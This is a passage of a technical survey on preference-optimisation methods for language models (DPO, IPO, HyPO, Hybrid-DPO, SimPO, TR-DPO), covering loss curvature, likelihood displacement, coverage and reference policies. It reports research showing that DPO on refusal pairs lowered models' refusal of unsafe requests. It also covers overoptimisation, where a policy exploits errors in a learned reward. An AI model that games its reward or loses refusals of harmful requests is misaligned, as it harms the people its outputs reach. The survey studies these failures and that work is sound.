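Here $m$ is a target margin between the two responses. SLiC's loss is zero once a pair reaches this target, so it no longer widens the margin, but it doesn't shrink a margin that is already larger.

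Agarwal and colleagues measure success against a benchmark policy $\pi^\star$, whose margin minimises the expected loss on every possible pair. For DPO with Bradley–Terry labels, this is the optimal KL-regularised policy. Suppose that training gets within $\epsilon$ of the lowest expected loss. If the loss is suitable for estimating probabilities and the policy class contains the benchmark, then

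$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi^\star\,\|\,\pi)\big]\le\sqrt{\frac{\epsilon}{c}}+\sqrt{\frac{C\epsilon}{c}}+\frac{e^{R}}{2}\cdot\frac{C\epsilon}{c}.$$

$C$ is a coverage coefficient for the benchmark policy, and $R$ limits the size of the margins. The new quantity, $c$, is the curvature of the loss, or how sharply the expected loss rises as the margins move away from their best values. If the loss is flat, a policy can nearly minimize it and still have badly wrong margins. The squared loss has the same curvature everywhere, but the logistic loss flattens exponentially as margins grow, for the same reason that the size of a reward gap is hard to estimate from near-certain preferences.

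They tested this on Reddit summaries with a 770-million-parameter T5 model and used a Gemini model to compare its summaries with the initial policy's. With the logistic loss, quality peaked after about 2,000 steps and then collapsed. With the squared loss, quality rose about as fast and stayed high. At the end of training, they measured the average margin and the curvature at that margin, expressed relative to $\beta z$.

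| Loss, with the reference policy as base | Average margin | Curvature |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic (DPO) | 73.2 | 0.00066 |
| Squared (IPO) | 4.7 | 2.0 |

The curvature differs by a factor of about 3,000. The factor $e^R$ differs even more. A margin of 73.2 gives about $6\times10^{31}$, which makes the bound vacuous for DPO, whereas a margin of 4.7 gives about 108. These numbers are too favourable because they use average margins, and the theorem requires a limit on every margin.

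The squared loss matches a model in which preference probabilities rise linearly with the reward gap, which Agarwal and colleagues consider less realistic than Bradley–Terry. Its benchmark policy may therefore be further from what a developer wants, but training reaches it more reliably, and that stability mattered more in this experiment.

### When both responses become less likely

In the same experiment, the logistic loss lowered the probabilities of both responses in each pair. The rejected response's probability fell faster, so the margin kept growing and the loss kept falling. The loss does not prevent this, because halving the probability of both responses leaves their ratio, and therefore the margin, unchanged.

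In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call it likelihood displacement when the average log-probability of the preferred responses falls even though training has reduced the loss. The lost probability goes to other responses. Displacement is harmless if those responses are as good as the preferred ones, such as the same answer in slightly different words. Razin and colleagues call it catastrophic if they are much worse.

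Earlier explanations for the fall in the preferred answer's probability were limited model capacity, long responses or interference between training examples. To rule these out, Razin and colleagues trained models with DPO on a single prompt with one-token answers. The prompt contained a statement, and the model had to say whether it agreed. The table shows the largest fall in the preferred answer's probability during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

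| Model | Preferred over rejected | Probability of preferred answer | Some answers that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | Yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Other spellings of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |

Training a model to answer "No" rather than "Never" could make it answer "Yes" because of how language models represent tokens. The model computes a vector for the text so far and scores each possible next token by the inner product of this vector with the token's vector. A DPO step moves the text's vector in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected one's. If the two tokens mean nearly the same thing, the subtraction removes most of what their vectors share.

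In a two-dimensional toy version, let the vectors be (1, 0) for "No", (1, 1) for "Never" and (−1, −1) for "Yes". The difference between "No" and "Never" is (0, −1), because their first coordinates are equal and cancel. Moving the text's vector by 3 in this direction lowers the score of "Never" by 3, leaves "No" unchanged and raises "Yes" by 3. If the probabilities began at 85% for "No", 5% for "Never" and 10% for "Yes", they end at about 30%, 0.1% and 70%. The margin between "No" and "Never" has grown, which lowers the loss, but the model now usually answers "Yes".

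For longer responses, Razin and colleagues measure similarity with a score based on the model's internal vectors. Let $S_w$ and $S_l$ be the sums of these vectors over the tokens of the preferred and rejected responses. The score is

$$\langle S_w,S_l\rangle-\|S_w\|^2,$$

and a higher value means that the pair is more likely to cause displacement. In UltraFeedback and another preference dataset, it identified the pairs that contributed most, while other similarity measures did not.

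When Razin and colleagues used DPO to train models to refuse unsafe requests, the refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT. For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses in the pair were refusals, so training lowered the probability of one refusal to favour the other, and some of the lost probability moved to responses that comply. Removing the pairs with the highest similarity scores prevented the drop in refusals, and worked better than adding a supervised term that directly raises the probability of the preferred response.

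This finding complicates the advice to sample pairs from the SFT policy. A model that refuses most unsafe requests will often produce two refusals. Such a pair matches the model's behaviour well but contains no example of the behaviour the developer wants to prevent.

A fall in both probabilities isn't always bad. If neither response is very good, a better policy should write both less often, as in the simulation with linear features, where DPO moved probability to the unseen best response. Huang and colleagues construct a case where the fall is harmful. A restricted policy class leads DPO to extrapolate wrongly, which lowers every response in the dataset below its reference probability.

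### How much coverage each route needs

Song and colleagues use the same freedom to show a formal difference between the two routes. Suppose the reference policy writes A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4, and never writes C. The rewards of A and B are 0 and 1, and $\beta=1$. The optimal policy writes A about 36% of the time and B about 64%. Another policy writes A 18% of the time, B 32%, and C, which could be a harmful response, 50%. Both policies have the same ratio of B to A, so they have the same DPO loss on any dataset sampled from the reference policy. But the second policy's KL divergence from the reference is infinite, so its regularised objective $J$ is minus infinity.

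One could object that this exploits the constant that preference labels can't determine. Song and colleagues therefore give DPO more than the labels provide. They assume that its implied rewards match the true rewards, constant included, with an average squared error of at most $\varepsilon$ on the reference policy's responses. Their counterexample lowers both implied rewards by $\sqrt\varepsilon$, which leaves a probability of

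$$1-e^{-\sqrt{\varepsilon}/\beta}$$

for the response that the reference never writes. With $\varepsilon=0.01$, this is about 10% for $\beta=1$ and 63% for $\beta=0.1$. They prove a similar result for IPO, even when it exactly minimises its expected loss. The squared loss limits the margin within each pair but doesn't limit how much probability leaves the pair. These results show that good training loss allows such a policy, not that DPO will always find one.

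This is compatible with the bound of Agarwal and colleagues, even though their bound requires coverage of only the benchmark policy. They assume that every response has at least some minimum probability under the reference policy, which rules out a response that the reference policy never produces. They also measure the divergence from the benchmark to the learned policy, which stays small if the learned policy puts a little probability on C. The KL penalty in $J$ runs in the other direction and is infinite if the learned policy puts any probability on C.

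All-policy coverage is enough to rescue DPO, and the proof also shows what the reward-model route does differently. Let $\hat r$ be the learned reward, whether it comes from a reward model or is implied by DPO, and let $\hat\pi$ be the policy that maximises the regularised objective for $\hat r$. Since $\hat\pi$ does at least as well as $\pi^*$ under $\hat r$, and the KL terms cancel,

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\le\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\big[r^*-\hat r\big]+\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}\big[\hat r-r^*\big].$$

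The shortfall thus depends on the reward errors on responses that either policy generates. The data bound the errors on responses from the reference policy, and a coverage coefficient converts this into a bound on the errors for either policy's responses. Because the DPO loss doesn't restrict which policy $\hat\pi$ can be, the coefficient has to hold for every policy. If it is $C_{\text{all}}$, the shortfall is at most of order $C_{\text{all}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}$.

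The reward-model route computes the KL penalty on the policy's own responses. If scores lie between $-R'$ and $R'$, the penalty keeps the policy's KL divergence from the reference policy to at most $2R'/\beta$. The data then has to cover only policies within that distance, and the shortfall is at most of order $C_{\text{KL}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, where the KL-ball coefficient $C_{\text{KL}}$ is never larger than $C_{\text{all}}$.

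The limit on the scores is essential because a reward model that gave C an infinite score would fail just as DPO does. Song and colleagues argue that the assumption is reasonable because developers routinely clip or normalise reward scores. DPO's implied reward has no built-in limit, since it is the logarithm of a ratio that can grow without bound.

The advantage can be small. In the original debugging example, where the reference writes C 1% of the time, $C_{\text{all}}$ is 100. If $\beta=1$ and the scores lie between −1.5 and 1.5, the KL ball has a radius of 3 and $C_{\text{KL}}$ is about 77. But the KL bound is loose here, because the exact optimum for scores in this range never multiplies a response's probability by more than $e^3$, or about 20.

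### If every response has some probability

A fair objection to the theorem as stated is that the infinite divergence in the counterexample can't occur with real language models, because they give every response a positive probability.

Now suppose the reference policy writes C once in a million attempts instead of never. A dataset of 100,000 pairs contains 200,000 responses, and there is an 82% chance that none of them is C. On a dataset without C, the DPO loss is still the same for the optimal policy and for the policy that writes C half the time. The second policy's divergence from the reference policy is now about 6.3 rather than infinite, but its behaviour is no better.

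The reward-model route still keeps C rare. With scores between −1.5 and 1.5 and $\beta=1$, the exact optimal policy produces C at most 20 times in a million, however wrong the score for C is. If the policy drifts towards C during training, C begins to appear among its sampled responses, and the penalty for it pushes the policy back. DPO doesn't sample from the policy during training, so it has no such correction. The two routes therefore still differ when the probabilities are positive, even though the argument no longer involves an infinity.

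A better reason to doubt that the counterexample describes real training is that it lets the probability of C take any value, whereas a neural network's parameters tie the probabilities of different responses together. Whether this helps depends on how the network generalises. The refusal experiments show that it can make things worse. Training on pairs of refusals made those models comply more often, even though they also gave every response some probability.

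### Adding fresh responses without new labels

The analysis points to a remedy. If DPO fails because nothing limits its KL divergence, a developer can add that limit and keep the rest. Song and colleagues' Hybrid Preference Optimization (HyPO) minimises

$$L_{\text{DPO}}(\pi)+\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the extra penalty. Each training step uses a batch of labelled pairs for the first term and a batch of fresh responses from the current policy for the second. No one labels or scores the fresh responses. Estimating the divergence takes only their probabilities under the two policies, so HyPO needs no reward model and still works from a fixed preference dataset.

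Song and colleagues compared it with DPO in the summarisation experiment mentioned earlier, using GPT-4 as the judge. The table gives averages over three runs, with standard deviations for the win rates.

| Model size | Method | Win rate | KL from reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion | DPO | 42.2% (± 2.5) | 44.9 |
| 1.4 billion | HyPO | 46.4% (± 2.4) | 27.1 |
| 2.8 billion | DPO | 44.4% (± 0.4) | 69.0 |
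| 2.8 billion | HyPO | 50.5% (± 1.9) | 49.0 |

The improvement for the larger model is well outside the variation between runs. The improvement for the smaller model is less certain with three runs. HyPO also drifted less from the reference policy than the other method did when both trained for five passes over the data instead of one.

They then trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback, updating only its last four layers. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of single instructions, the length-adjusted win rate rose from 26.0% to 28.4% with DPO and to 30.7% with HyPO. On MT-Bench, which uses two-turn conversations, DPO lowered the average score from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO left it almost unchanged at 8.09.

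HyPO's divergences are still large, and its win rates on summaries are still below published results for PPO, so limiting the divergence explains only part of the gap between the two routes. Song and colleagues suggest that a separately learned reward function may also generalise better.

### When the models can't represent the answer

That possibility depends on what each model can represent. Shi, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, compare the routes when the class of reward models doesn't contain the true reward, the class of policies doesn't contain the optimal policy, or both. They first assume unlimited preference data and perfect optimisation, to separate this question from coverage and sampling error.

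In a variant of the debugging example, the SFT model writes A 60% of the time and B and C 20% each. The rewards for A, B and C are 0, 1 and 5, and $\beta=1$. A restricted reward model can't distinguish B from C, so it gives them the same score. A restricted policy can't distinguish them either, so it multiplies both probabilities by the same factor. The table gives the value of $J$ that each route reaches.

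| Reward model | Policy | Reward-model route | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | Unrestricted | 3.43 | 3.43 |
| Unrestricted | Restricted | 2.16 | 2.07 |
| Restricted | Unrestricted | 2.07 | 3.43 |
| Restricted | Restricted | 2.07 | 2.07 |

When only the policy is restricted, the reward-model route learns the true rewards and then finds the best policy available. B and C have an average reward of 3, so it multiplies their odds against A by $e^3$, about 20. DPO instead fits a single reward gap to the preferences. Labellers choose B over A 73% of the time and C over A 99%, which averages 86% and implies a gap of only 1.83, so DPO multiplies the odds by about 6. The logistic curve is almost flat at C's reward, so C's much higher reward barely affects the fit.

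When only the reward model is restricted, the reward-model route makes the same averaging error when fitting the scores, and the flexible policy can't undo it. DPO finds the optimum because it has no separate reward model to restrict.

Shi and colleagues prove that these patterns hold generally. The reward-model route does at least as well as DPO when only the policy class is too small, and DPO does at least as well when only the reward class is too small. When both are too small, the two routes perform equally well if the classes can represent exactly the same reward differences. If one class is richer, either route can do better, depending on the problem. Collecting new preference labels on the policy's current responses doesn't necessarily close the performance gap when the policy class is the limiting one, though it can help when both classes are equally limited.

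For language models, Shi and colleagues argue that the policy is more likely than the reward model to be the weak part. A reward model only has to score the finished response, while a policy has to generate it one token at a time. The probabilities the policy needs for each token depend on how good the possible continuations are and how likely the reference policy is to generate them, so a simple reward can require a complicated policy. This would help explain why InstructGPT's reward model could have 6 billion parameters when its largest policy had 175 billion.

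The same difference affects how much data each route needs. Shi and colleagues construct a task with two-token responses in which only $k$ of $d$ features affect the reward of the first token. With $n$ pairs, a reward model trained to favour sparse solutions has an average squared error of order at most $\sqrt{k\log d/n}$. For DPO, the error is at least of order $d/n$, because the value of possible second tokens makes the first token's target depend on all the features. Ignoring constants, the bounds are about 0.13 and 0.5 for $k=5$, $d=1{,}000$ and 2,000 pairs. DPO's bound falls faster as $n$ grows, so in this example the bounds show an advantage for the reward model only below about 29,000 pairs.

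Their experiments used GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters), with an existing harmlessness classifier as the true reward. They weakened the policy by freezing the first half of its layers and weakened the reward model by training only its last block and output layer. The reward-model route did better when only the policy was weak, and DPO did better when only the reward model was weak. These runs used a version of DPO that obtains new labels during training, so they don't directly test DPO on fixed pairs.

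In another experiment, Shi and colleagues trained reward models and DPO policies on fixed sets of 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons and measured how well each learned the preferences. The reward models did better relative to the DPO policies as the datasets became smaller, both for labels about which response was better overall and for labels about which was safer.

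## The reference policy: sampler, starting point and anchor

So far, a single SFT model has filled four roles as the reference policy. In the standard procedure of Rafailov and colleagues, it generates the responses that people compare, and preference training starts from its weights. It also anchors the KL penalty, and the DPO loss normalises the trained policy's probabilities by dividing them by the SFT model's. In theoretical work, a reference policy can also serve as a baseline. Because comparisons reveal only differences in reward, some algorithms subtract the baseline policy's average reward before comparing other policies.

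Different models can serve as the sampling policy, the starting point and the anchor. The distinction between the sampling policy and the anchor matters most. If the sampling policy gives every response some probability and the model of rewards and preferences is correct, the choice of sampling policy affects only how accurately a finite dataset identifies the policy that training aims for. With unlimited data, the choice makes no difference. The anchor is part of the training objective, so changing it changes the policy that training aims for, however many labels the developer collects.

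### Swapping one job at a time

In the debugging example, the SFT model writes A, B and C with probabilities 0.60, 0.39 and 0.01, and their rewards are 0, 1 and 3. Suppose a second model writes each answer with probability 1/3. The table shows what happens for $\beta=1$ when the second model replaces the SFT model in only one role.

| Job of the second model | Target policy (A, B, C) | Effect with limited data or training |
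|---|---|---|
| None | 0.32, 0.57, 0.11 | – |
| Sampler | 0.32, 0.57, 0.11 | Far more evidence about C |
| Starting point | 0.32, 0.57, 0.11 | A short run leaves C too likely |
| Anchor of the KL penalty | 0.04, 0.11, 0.84 | – |
| Normaliser in the DPO loss | 0.04, 0.11, 0.84 | – |
| Baseline | 0.32, 0.57, 0.11 | A cautious algorithm hedges differently |

Using the second model as the sampler makes the dataset much more informative. About 444 of 1,000 pairs now compare C with another answer, up from 20. By the usual large-sample formula, the standard error of the estimated reward gap between C and B falls from about 0.86 to 0.18.

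Using it as the anchor changes the target from a policy that mostly suggests the workaround to one that finds the bug 84% of the time. This is because C now starts with a probability of 1/3 instead of 1/100, while the labels and rewards are the same.

Swapping the normaliser in DPO has the same effect, because DPO has no separate KL penalty and the normaliser is its only anchor. Agarwal and colleagues derive that, for Bradley–Terry labels, the policy that minimises the expected loss has log-probabilities equal to the scaled reward plus the log of the normaliser, up to a constant for each prompt.

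The starting point matters because training usually stops early. If training always ran to convergence and the policy could take any form, the starting point would make no difference, because the KL-regularised objective has a single maximum. If DPO starts from the second model and normalises by the SFT model, its implied reward gap between C and B is 3.7 before the first step, although the true gap is 2. Training should therefore make C less likely relative to B, but a short run leaves C too likely. Agarwal and colleagues point out that stopping gradient descent early amounts to limiting how far the weights move from their initial values. A short run therefore keeps a policy close to its starting point even if the loss contains no reference policy.

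The baseline matters only while the rewards are uncertain. Zhan and colleagues keep every reward function that fits the labels nearly as well as the best one, and judge a policy by its smallest lead over the baseline across those functions. Suppose the labels determine the rewards of A and B, but C's reward could be either 3 or −1. With the SFT model as the baseline, the best policy under this rule writes B 99% of the time and C 1%. With the second model as the baseline, it writes B 67% of the time and C 33%. In both cases, the best policy replaces A with B and keeps C exactly as common as it is under the baseline, so C's unknown reward cancels. Once the labels also determine C's reward, subtracting the baseline's reward changes every policy's score by the same amount, so the baseline no longer affects the choice.

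Zhan and colleagues recommend using the policy that generated the data as the baseline. Any baseline has a lead of zero over itself under every reward function, so the chosen policy's smallest lead can't be negative. If the true reward is among the functions kept, the chosen policy is at least as good as the one that generated the data. The dataset also necessarily covers this baseline, which keeps the coverage requirement manageable.

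### When the sampling policy does change the answer

All three conditions for ignoring the choice of sampling policy fail to some extent in practice. With limited data, the error depends on coverage. Kim and colleagues prove that, for a large enough dataset of $n$ pairs, the worst-case KL divergence from the target policy to the learned one is at least of order $C/n$, where $C$ depends on how well the sampling policy covers the target's features. They note that if another language model generated the responses, the bound depends on that model's coverage instead of the SFT model's. If the sampling policy never generates a particular response, the reward of that response can be inferred only from features it shares with sampled responses.

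Agarwal and colleagues assume that the model is correct, meaning that a single policy in the class minimises the expected loss on every possible pair. That policy is then the best one however often each pair appears. If no such policy exists, training has to trade errors on some pairs against errors on others, and the sampling policy determines how much weight each pair gets.

Suppose a reward model can't give B and C different scores. On data from the SFT model, nearly all comparisons with A involve B, and the reward model learns to score B and C 1.03 above A. On data from the second model, half of the comparisons with A involve C, and the learned difference is 1.67. With the SFT model as the anchor and $\beta=1$, the final policy writes A 35% of the time in the first case and 22% in the second. More labels would make both percentages more precise but would not remove the difference between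 them.

### When another model wrote the responses

Developers often train on public datasets such as UltraFeedback, whose responses come from a pool of other models. This mismatch isn't necessarily a disadvantage, because a pool with stronger models may contain many good answers that the developer's own model rarely writes, as the second model does in the example.

The dataset may contain little information about the mistakes the developer's model makes. Suppose a stronger model writes B half the time, C half the time and A never. Labels on its responses show that C is better than B, but they provide no evidence against A, which makes up 60% of the SFT model's answers. The DPO loss therefore puts no limit on A's share of the probability. A KL penalty would keep the policy near the SFT model, and so keep much of its probability on A, which nobody has judged.

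When the SFT model that generated the data isn't available, Rafailov and colleagues suggest fine-tuning a model on the preferred responses in the dataset and using it as the reference policy for DPO. They intend this to reduce the gap between the true sampling policy and the reference. Agarwal and colleagues took a similar step before their experiment on Reddit summaries, so that their T5 model would give the responses in the data a reasonable likelihood.

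The remedy makes the reference policy resemble the data, so a policy that stays close to the reference is more likely to produce responses like the labelled ones. But it doesn't recover the sampling policy, because preferred responses aren't a random sample of responses. If the second model wrote the pairs in the debugging example, the preferred responses would be 18% A, 30% B and 52% C. A reference policy fitted to them partly reflects the labellers' judgement, and DPO then applies the same judgement again. For $\beta=1$ the target becomes 2% A, 7% B and 91% C, whereas C would get 84% if the reference were the second model itself. Fine-tuning on both responses in every pair would bring the reference closer to the sampling policy, but would also train it to imitate the rejected responses.

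Fine-tuning also cannot add information about responses that are missing from the dataset. If the stronger model never wrote A, the fitted reference may write A less often, but only because it imitates the dataset, not because anyone judged A to be worse. A preferred response is only the better of two, so if both were poor, the reference learns to write a poor answer, and the anchor then keeps the policy close to that reference.

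### Removing the reference from the loss

Some researchers argue that the reference doesn't belong in the loss. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-Based Preference Optimization* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) summarises their objection. DPO trains the policy to favour the preferred response by more than the reference does, but the trained policy generates text using only its own probabilities. Yuan and colleagues cite evidence that after DPO, the response with the higher implied reward is also the more likely one in only about half of pairs.

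SimPO, a method from 2024, removes the reference policy. It compares the average log-probability per token of the two responses and trains the model to make the preferred response's average higher by a target margin. This avoids storing a second model and computing its probabilities during training.

Low agreement between implied rewards and likelihoods doesn't show that DPO has failed, though. In the debugging example, the exact optimum for $\beta=1$ gives B the highest probability, then A, then C, while the rewards rank C first, then B, then A. The two rankings disagree on two of the three pairs even though training has reached its target. They disagree because the anchor gives C a low probability and the penalty is strong enough to keep it low. With $\beta=0.5$ and the same anchor, the rankings agree on every pair.

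Removing the normaliser is equivalent to using one that gives every response the same probability. This works well in a problem with three sensible answers, where the same swap raised C to 84%. A uniform distribution would be a strange target for a language model, because nearly all of the $10^{47}$ or so possible ten-token responses are gibberish. A single good response would need a reward about $108\beta$ higher than that of the gibberish to have half of the total probability. Methods without a reference can still produce fluent text because they start from a fluent model and train for a limited time, so the starting point does much of the anchoring.

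In their summarisation experiment, Agarwal and colleagues measured the effect of dropping the normaliser. They trained with and without it for 20,000 steps, using both DPO's logistic loss and IPO's squared loss.

With the squared loss, a Gemini judge rated the version with the normaliser higher, by a margin Agarwal and colleagues call "small, but consistent". With the logistic loss, the two versions did about equally well against the initial model. In direct comparisons, the judge slightly preferred the version without the normaliser early in training and strongly preferred the version with it after about 5,000 steps, but by then both had collapsed and were producing bad summaries.

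The choice of loss affected the margins much more than the normaliser did. Without the normaliser, the average margins at the end of training were 72.9 for the logistic loss and 4.9 for the squared loss, and both were almost the same with it.

This experiment probably understates the harm of having no reference at all, because it removed only one of the reference policy's roles. Both versions started from the same fine-tuned model and included a small KL penalty (weight 0.005) that kept them close to it.

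### Updating or strengthening the reference

Other researchers keep the reference policy but change which model they use for it. TR-DPO (Trust-Region DPO) updates the reference during training so that it follows the policy. Yuan and colleagues cite findings that these updates reduce overoptimisation, and that a stronger or better-matched reference improves stability and final performance.

A simple calculation shows what updating does to the target. Suppose training reaches the optimum for $\beta=1$, that policy becomes the new reference, and training on the same rewards begins again. Each round multiplies every response's probability by another factor of $e^{r/\beta}$ before rescaling, so after $k$ rounds the policy is

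$$\pi_k(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{k\,r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

This is the optimum for the original reference with $\beta/k$ in place of $\beta$. In the debugging example, C rises from 11% after one round to 54% after two and 91% after three. Each round changes the policy by a limited amount, but nothing limits the total change, and with enough rounds the policy would write C every time. TR-DPO can update the reference before the policy reaches each optimum, so the formula gives the direction of the change but not the exact result. Repeated updates amplify errors in the learned reward in the same way.

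A reference model that has already had preference training has a similar effect. If that training used the same labels, they influence the final policy twice, as they do when the remedy is fine-tuning on preferred responses. A better result from a stronger reference may therefore come partly from a weaker effective penalty, so a fair comparison would also run ordinary DPO with a smaller $\beta$.

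A developer can also use several reference models at once. *Intelligently Weighting Multiple Reference Models for Direct Preference Optimization of LLMs* (2025) describes a version of DPO that computes a separate loss for each one and minimises the weighted sum.

### Using the reference on only some pairs

Yuan and colleagues propose a compromise, Hybrid-DPO (HyPO), that keeps the reference where it agrees with the label and ignores it elsewhere. It is unrelated to Song and colleagues' earlier Hybrid Preference Optimization, also abbreviated HyPO, which adds a KL penalty on fresh responses.

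Let $\Delta_\pi$ be the policy's log-probability for the preferred response minus its log-probability for the rejected one, and let $\Delta_{\text{ref}}$ be the same difference under the reference. The DPO loss depends on $\Delta_\pi-\Delta_{\text{ref}}$. Yuan and colleagues call a pair pessimistic if the reference gives the rejected response the higher probability ($\Delta_{\text{ref}}<0$).

Their example has $\beta=1$, $\Delta_{\text{ref}}=-3$ and $\Delta_\pi=-1$. The reference makes the rejected response about 20 times as likely as the preferred one, and training has cut this to 2.7 times. The policy still makes the rejected response more likely, but its margin relative to the reference is already 2. DPO weights the pair's gradient by $\sigma(-2)$, or about 0.12, so learning slows well before the preferred response becomes the more likely one, which Yuan and colleagues call premature satisfaction.

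Hybrid-DPO replaces $\Delta_{\text{ref}}$ with $\max\{0,\Delta_{\text{ref}}\}$. The table compares the gradient weights for this pair and for one where the reference agrees with the label.

| Reference margin | Policy margin | DPO | No reference | Hybrid-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | −1 | 0.12 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.27 | 0.88 |

The slowdown depends heavily on $\beta$. Yuan and colleagues used $\beta=0.01$ in their direct comparison with DPO. At that value, a relative margin of 2 lowers the weight only from its starting value of 0.5 to 0.495, and a margin of 200 lowers it to 0.12.

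Pessimistic pairs are common. Yuan and colleagues calculated $\Delta_{\text{ref}}$ for the UltraFeedback training set under the Llama-3-8B base model, an SFT version and a version aligned with SimPO. Stronger references were pessimistic less often, but even the aligned model gave the rejected response the higher probability in about 45% of pairs. A better reference alone therefore can't remove the problem.

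Part of this figure may reflect length. Yuan and colleagues summed each response's token log-probabilities without adjusting for length. If each token has a probability of one half, 20 extra tokens lower the total by about 14, so a longer preferred response can look much less likely even if the model assigns every token the same probability.

Ignoring the reference on some pairs also changes the target policy. In the debugging example, the odds of C against B that minimise the loss on that pair are 0.19 to 1 under DPO, 7.4 to 1 without a reference and 6.4 to 1 under Hybrid-DPO. Most labels on this pair contradict the SFT model, which rarely writes C, so Hybrid-DPO discards most of that model's influence.

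The best odds for different pairs are also no longer consistent with each other. They are 2.4 to 1 for B against A and 6.4 to 1 for C against B, which together imply about 15.7 to 1 for C against A. But the best odds for C against A alone are 19.1 to 1. No policy can satisfy all three, so the result depends on how often each pair appears. With Hybrid-DPO, the sampling policy can therefore affect the result even with unlimited data and an unrestricted policy.

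Hybrid-DPO may still work better in practice, and Yuan and colleagues report consistent gains. They trained the same Llama-3-8B SFT model on UltraFeedback with DPO and with Hybrid-DPO, using identical settings and the SFT model as the reference. Hybrid-DPO won 55.9% of head-to-head comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0. Its policy gave the preferred response the higher probability in 60.4% of held-out pairs, compared with 55.9% for DPO.

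Their main benchmark results use a stronger version of the method, which takes a model already aligned with SimPO as its reference and raises the required margin by a further 10. The table gives length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a GPT-4 model compares each response with one of its own.

| Model | DPO | SimPO | TR-DPO | Hybrid-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, base | 22.6% | 27.3% | 24.9% | 32.8% |
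| Mistral-7B, instruct | 35.1% | 38.4% | 36.5% | 38.9% |
| Llama-3-8B, base | 24.3% | 30.7% | 31.8% | 34.7% |
| Llama-3-8B, instruct | 40.9% | 46.0% | 46.7% | 49.5% |

Hybrid-DPO also has the highest score for all four models on Arena-Hard, another benchmark with a GPT-4 judge. SimPO, which removes the reference, and TR-DPO, which updates it, both beat ordinary DPO in every comparison. SimPO does better than TR-DPO on both Mistral models and worse on both Llama models, so these results don't settle which approach is better.

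Much of Hybrid-DPO's advantage comes from two additions, an extra margin and an aligned reference. For the Llama-3-8B base model, ignoring the reference on pessimistic pairs raises the length-adjusted win rate from 24.3% to 28.8%. Adding the margin raises it to 29.3%, and adding the aligned reference as well raises it to 34.7%. Without either addition, the method is behind SimPO on the length-adjusted rate (28.8% to 30.7%) but ahead on the unadjusted rate (28.5% to 26.2%).

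Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that noisy labels pose a risk. If the reference favours the better response and the labeller picks the worse one by mistake, DPO's small weight of 0.12 limits the bad label's effect on the policy, while Hybrid-DPO's weight of 0.73 keeps pushing the policy towards the worse response. With only one label per pair, an algorithm can't determine from the pair alone whether the reference or the labeller is wrong.

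## Overoptimisation and pessimism: acting on uncertain rewards

A learned reward function contains errors, and a policy trained to score highly will exploit the errors that raise its score. Overoptimisation occurs when the policy's true quality falls while its score under the learned reward keeps rising. Zhu and colleagues cite a 2022 observation by Gao and colleagues that the true reward first rises and then falls as a policy trains against a reward model. Huang and colleagues cite later work, including a 2024 paper by Rafailov and colleagues, that found a similar decline in direct methods such as DPO.

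Huang and colleagues also measured the decline in 2025, using DPO to train a one-billion-parameter Pythia model to summarise Reddit posts, with GPT-4o as the judge. The model's win rate against a baseline was 55.8% after one pass over the data, 50.3% after two and 38.0% after four. In the two-pass runs, quality peaked about halfway through the first pass.

Overoptimisation can occur because the dataset contains too little information for any algorithm to do better, or because the algorithm uses that information badly. The two-worlds argument in the coverage section established the first cause for responses that the data never cover. But if an algorithm's policy is much worse than the best policy that the data cover, the problem is the algorithm. The usual remedy in offline reinforcement learning is pessimism, which means evaluating each policy under the least favourable reward function that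 still fits the data.

### How one label can mislead a greedy policy

Zhu and colleagues prove that choosing the response with the highest reward under the maximum-likelihood estimate can fail at any sample size. Their example has four responses with known features, and the true reward weights are (−1, 0.1, 0.9).

| Response | Features | True reward | Comparisons in the dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
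| 1 | (1, 1, 0) | −0.9 | n − 1, all with response 2 |
| 2 | (1, 0, 0) | −1 | n − 1 with response 1, one with response 3 |
| 3 | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | One, with response 2 |
| 4 | (0, 1, 0) | 0.1 | None |

Only the comparison of responses 2 and 3 provides evidence about the first feature. The labeller picks response 2, the worse one, with probability $\sigma(-1)$, or about 27%. If that happens and the dataset is large, maximum likelihood almost certainly gives the first feature a positive weight, and the greedy policy outputs response 1 or 2. Either one has a reward at least 1 lower than that of response 4, the best response. The other $n-1$ comparisons are between responses 1 and 2, which have the same first feature, so they can't correct the mistake.

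Zhu and colleagues conclude that the expected loss is at least 0.1 for every $n$ above 1, although one step of their proof assumes $n>500$. For large datasets the expected loss is about 0.27. The example changes with $n$ because exactly one of the $n$ comparisons is always informative. If informative comparisons made up a fixed share of the data, more labels would eventually correct the error. The theorem therefore shows that no sample size by itself makes greedy choice safe.

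The pessimistic version subtracts a penalty for uncertainty. Let $\phi_\pi$ be the average features of a policy's responses and $v$ the features of a baseline. The algorithm picks the policy that maximises

$$\hat\theta^\top(\phi_\pi-v)-f\sqrt{(\phi_\pi-v)^\top(\Sigma_D+\lambda I)^{-1}(\phi_\pi-v)}.$$

Here $\hat\theta$ and $\Sigma_D$ are the estimated weights and the matrix of feature differences from earlier, $\lambda$ is a small positive number, and $f$ sets how cautious the algorithm is. The penalty is large for features with few comparisons in the data.

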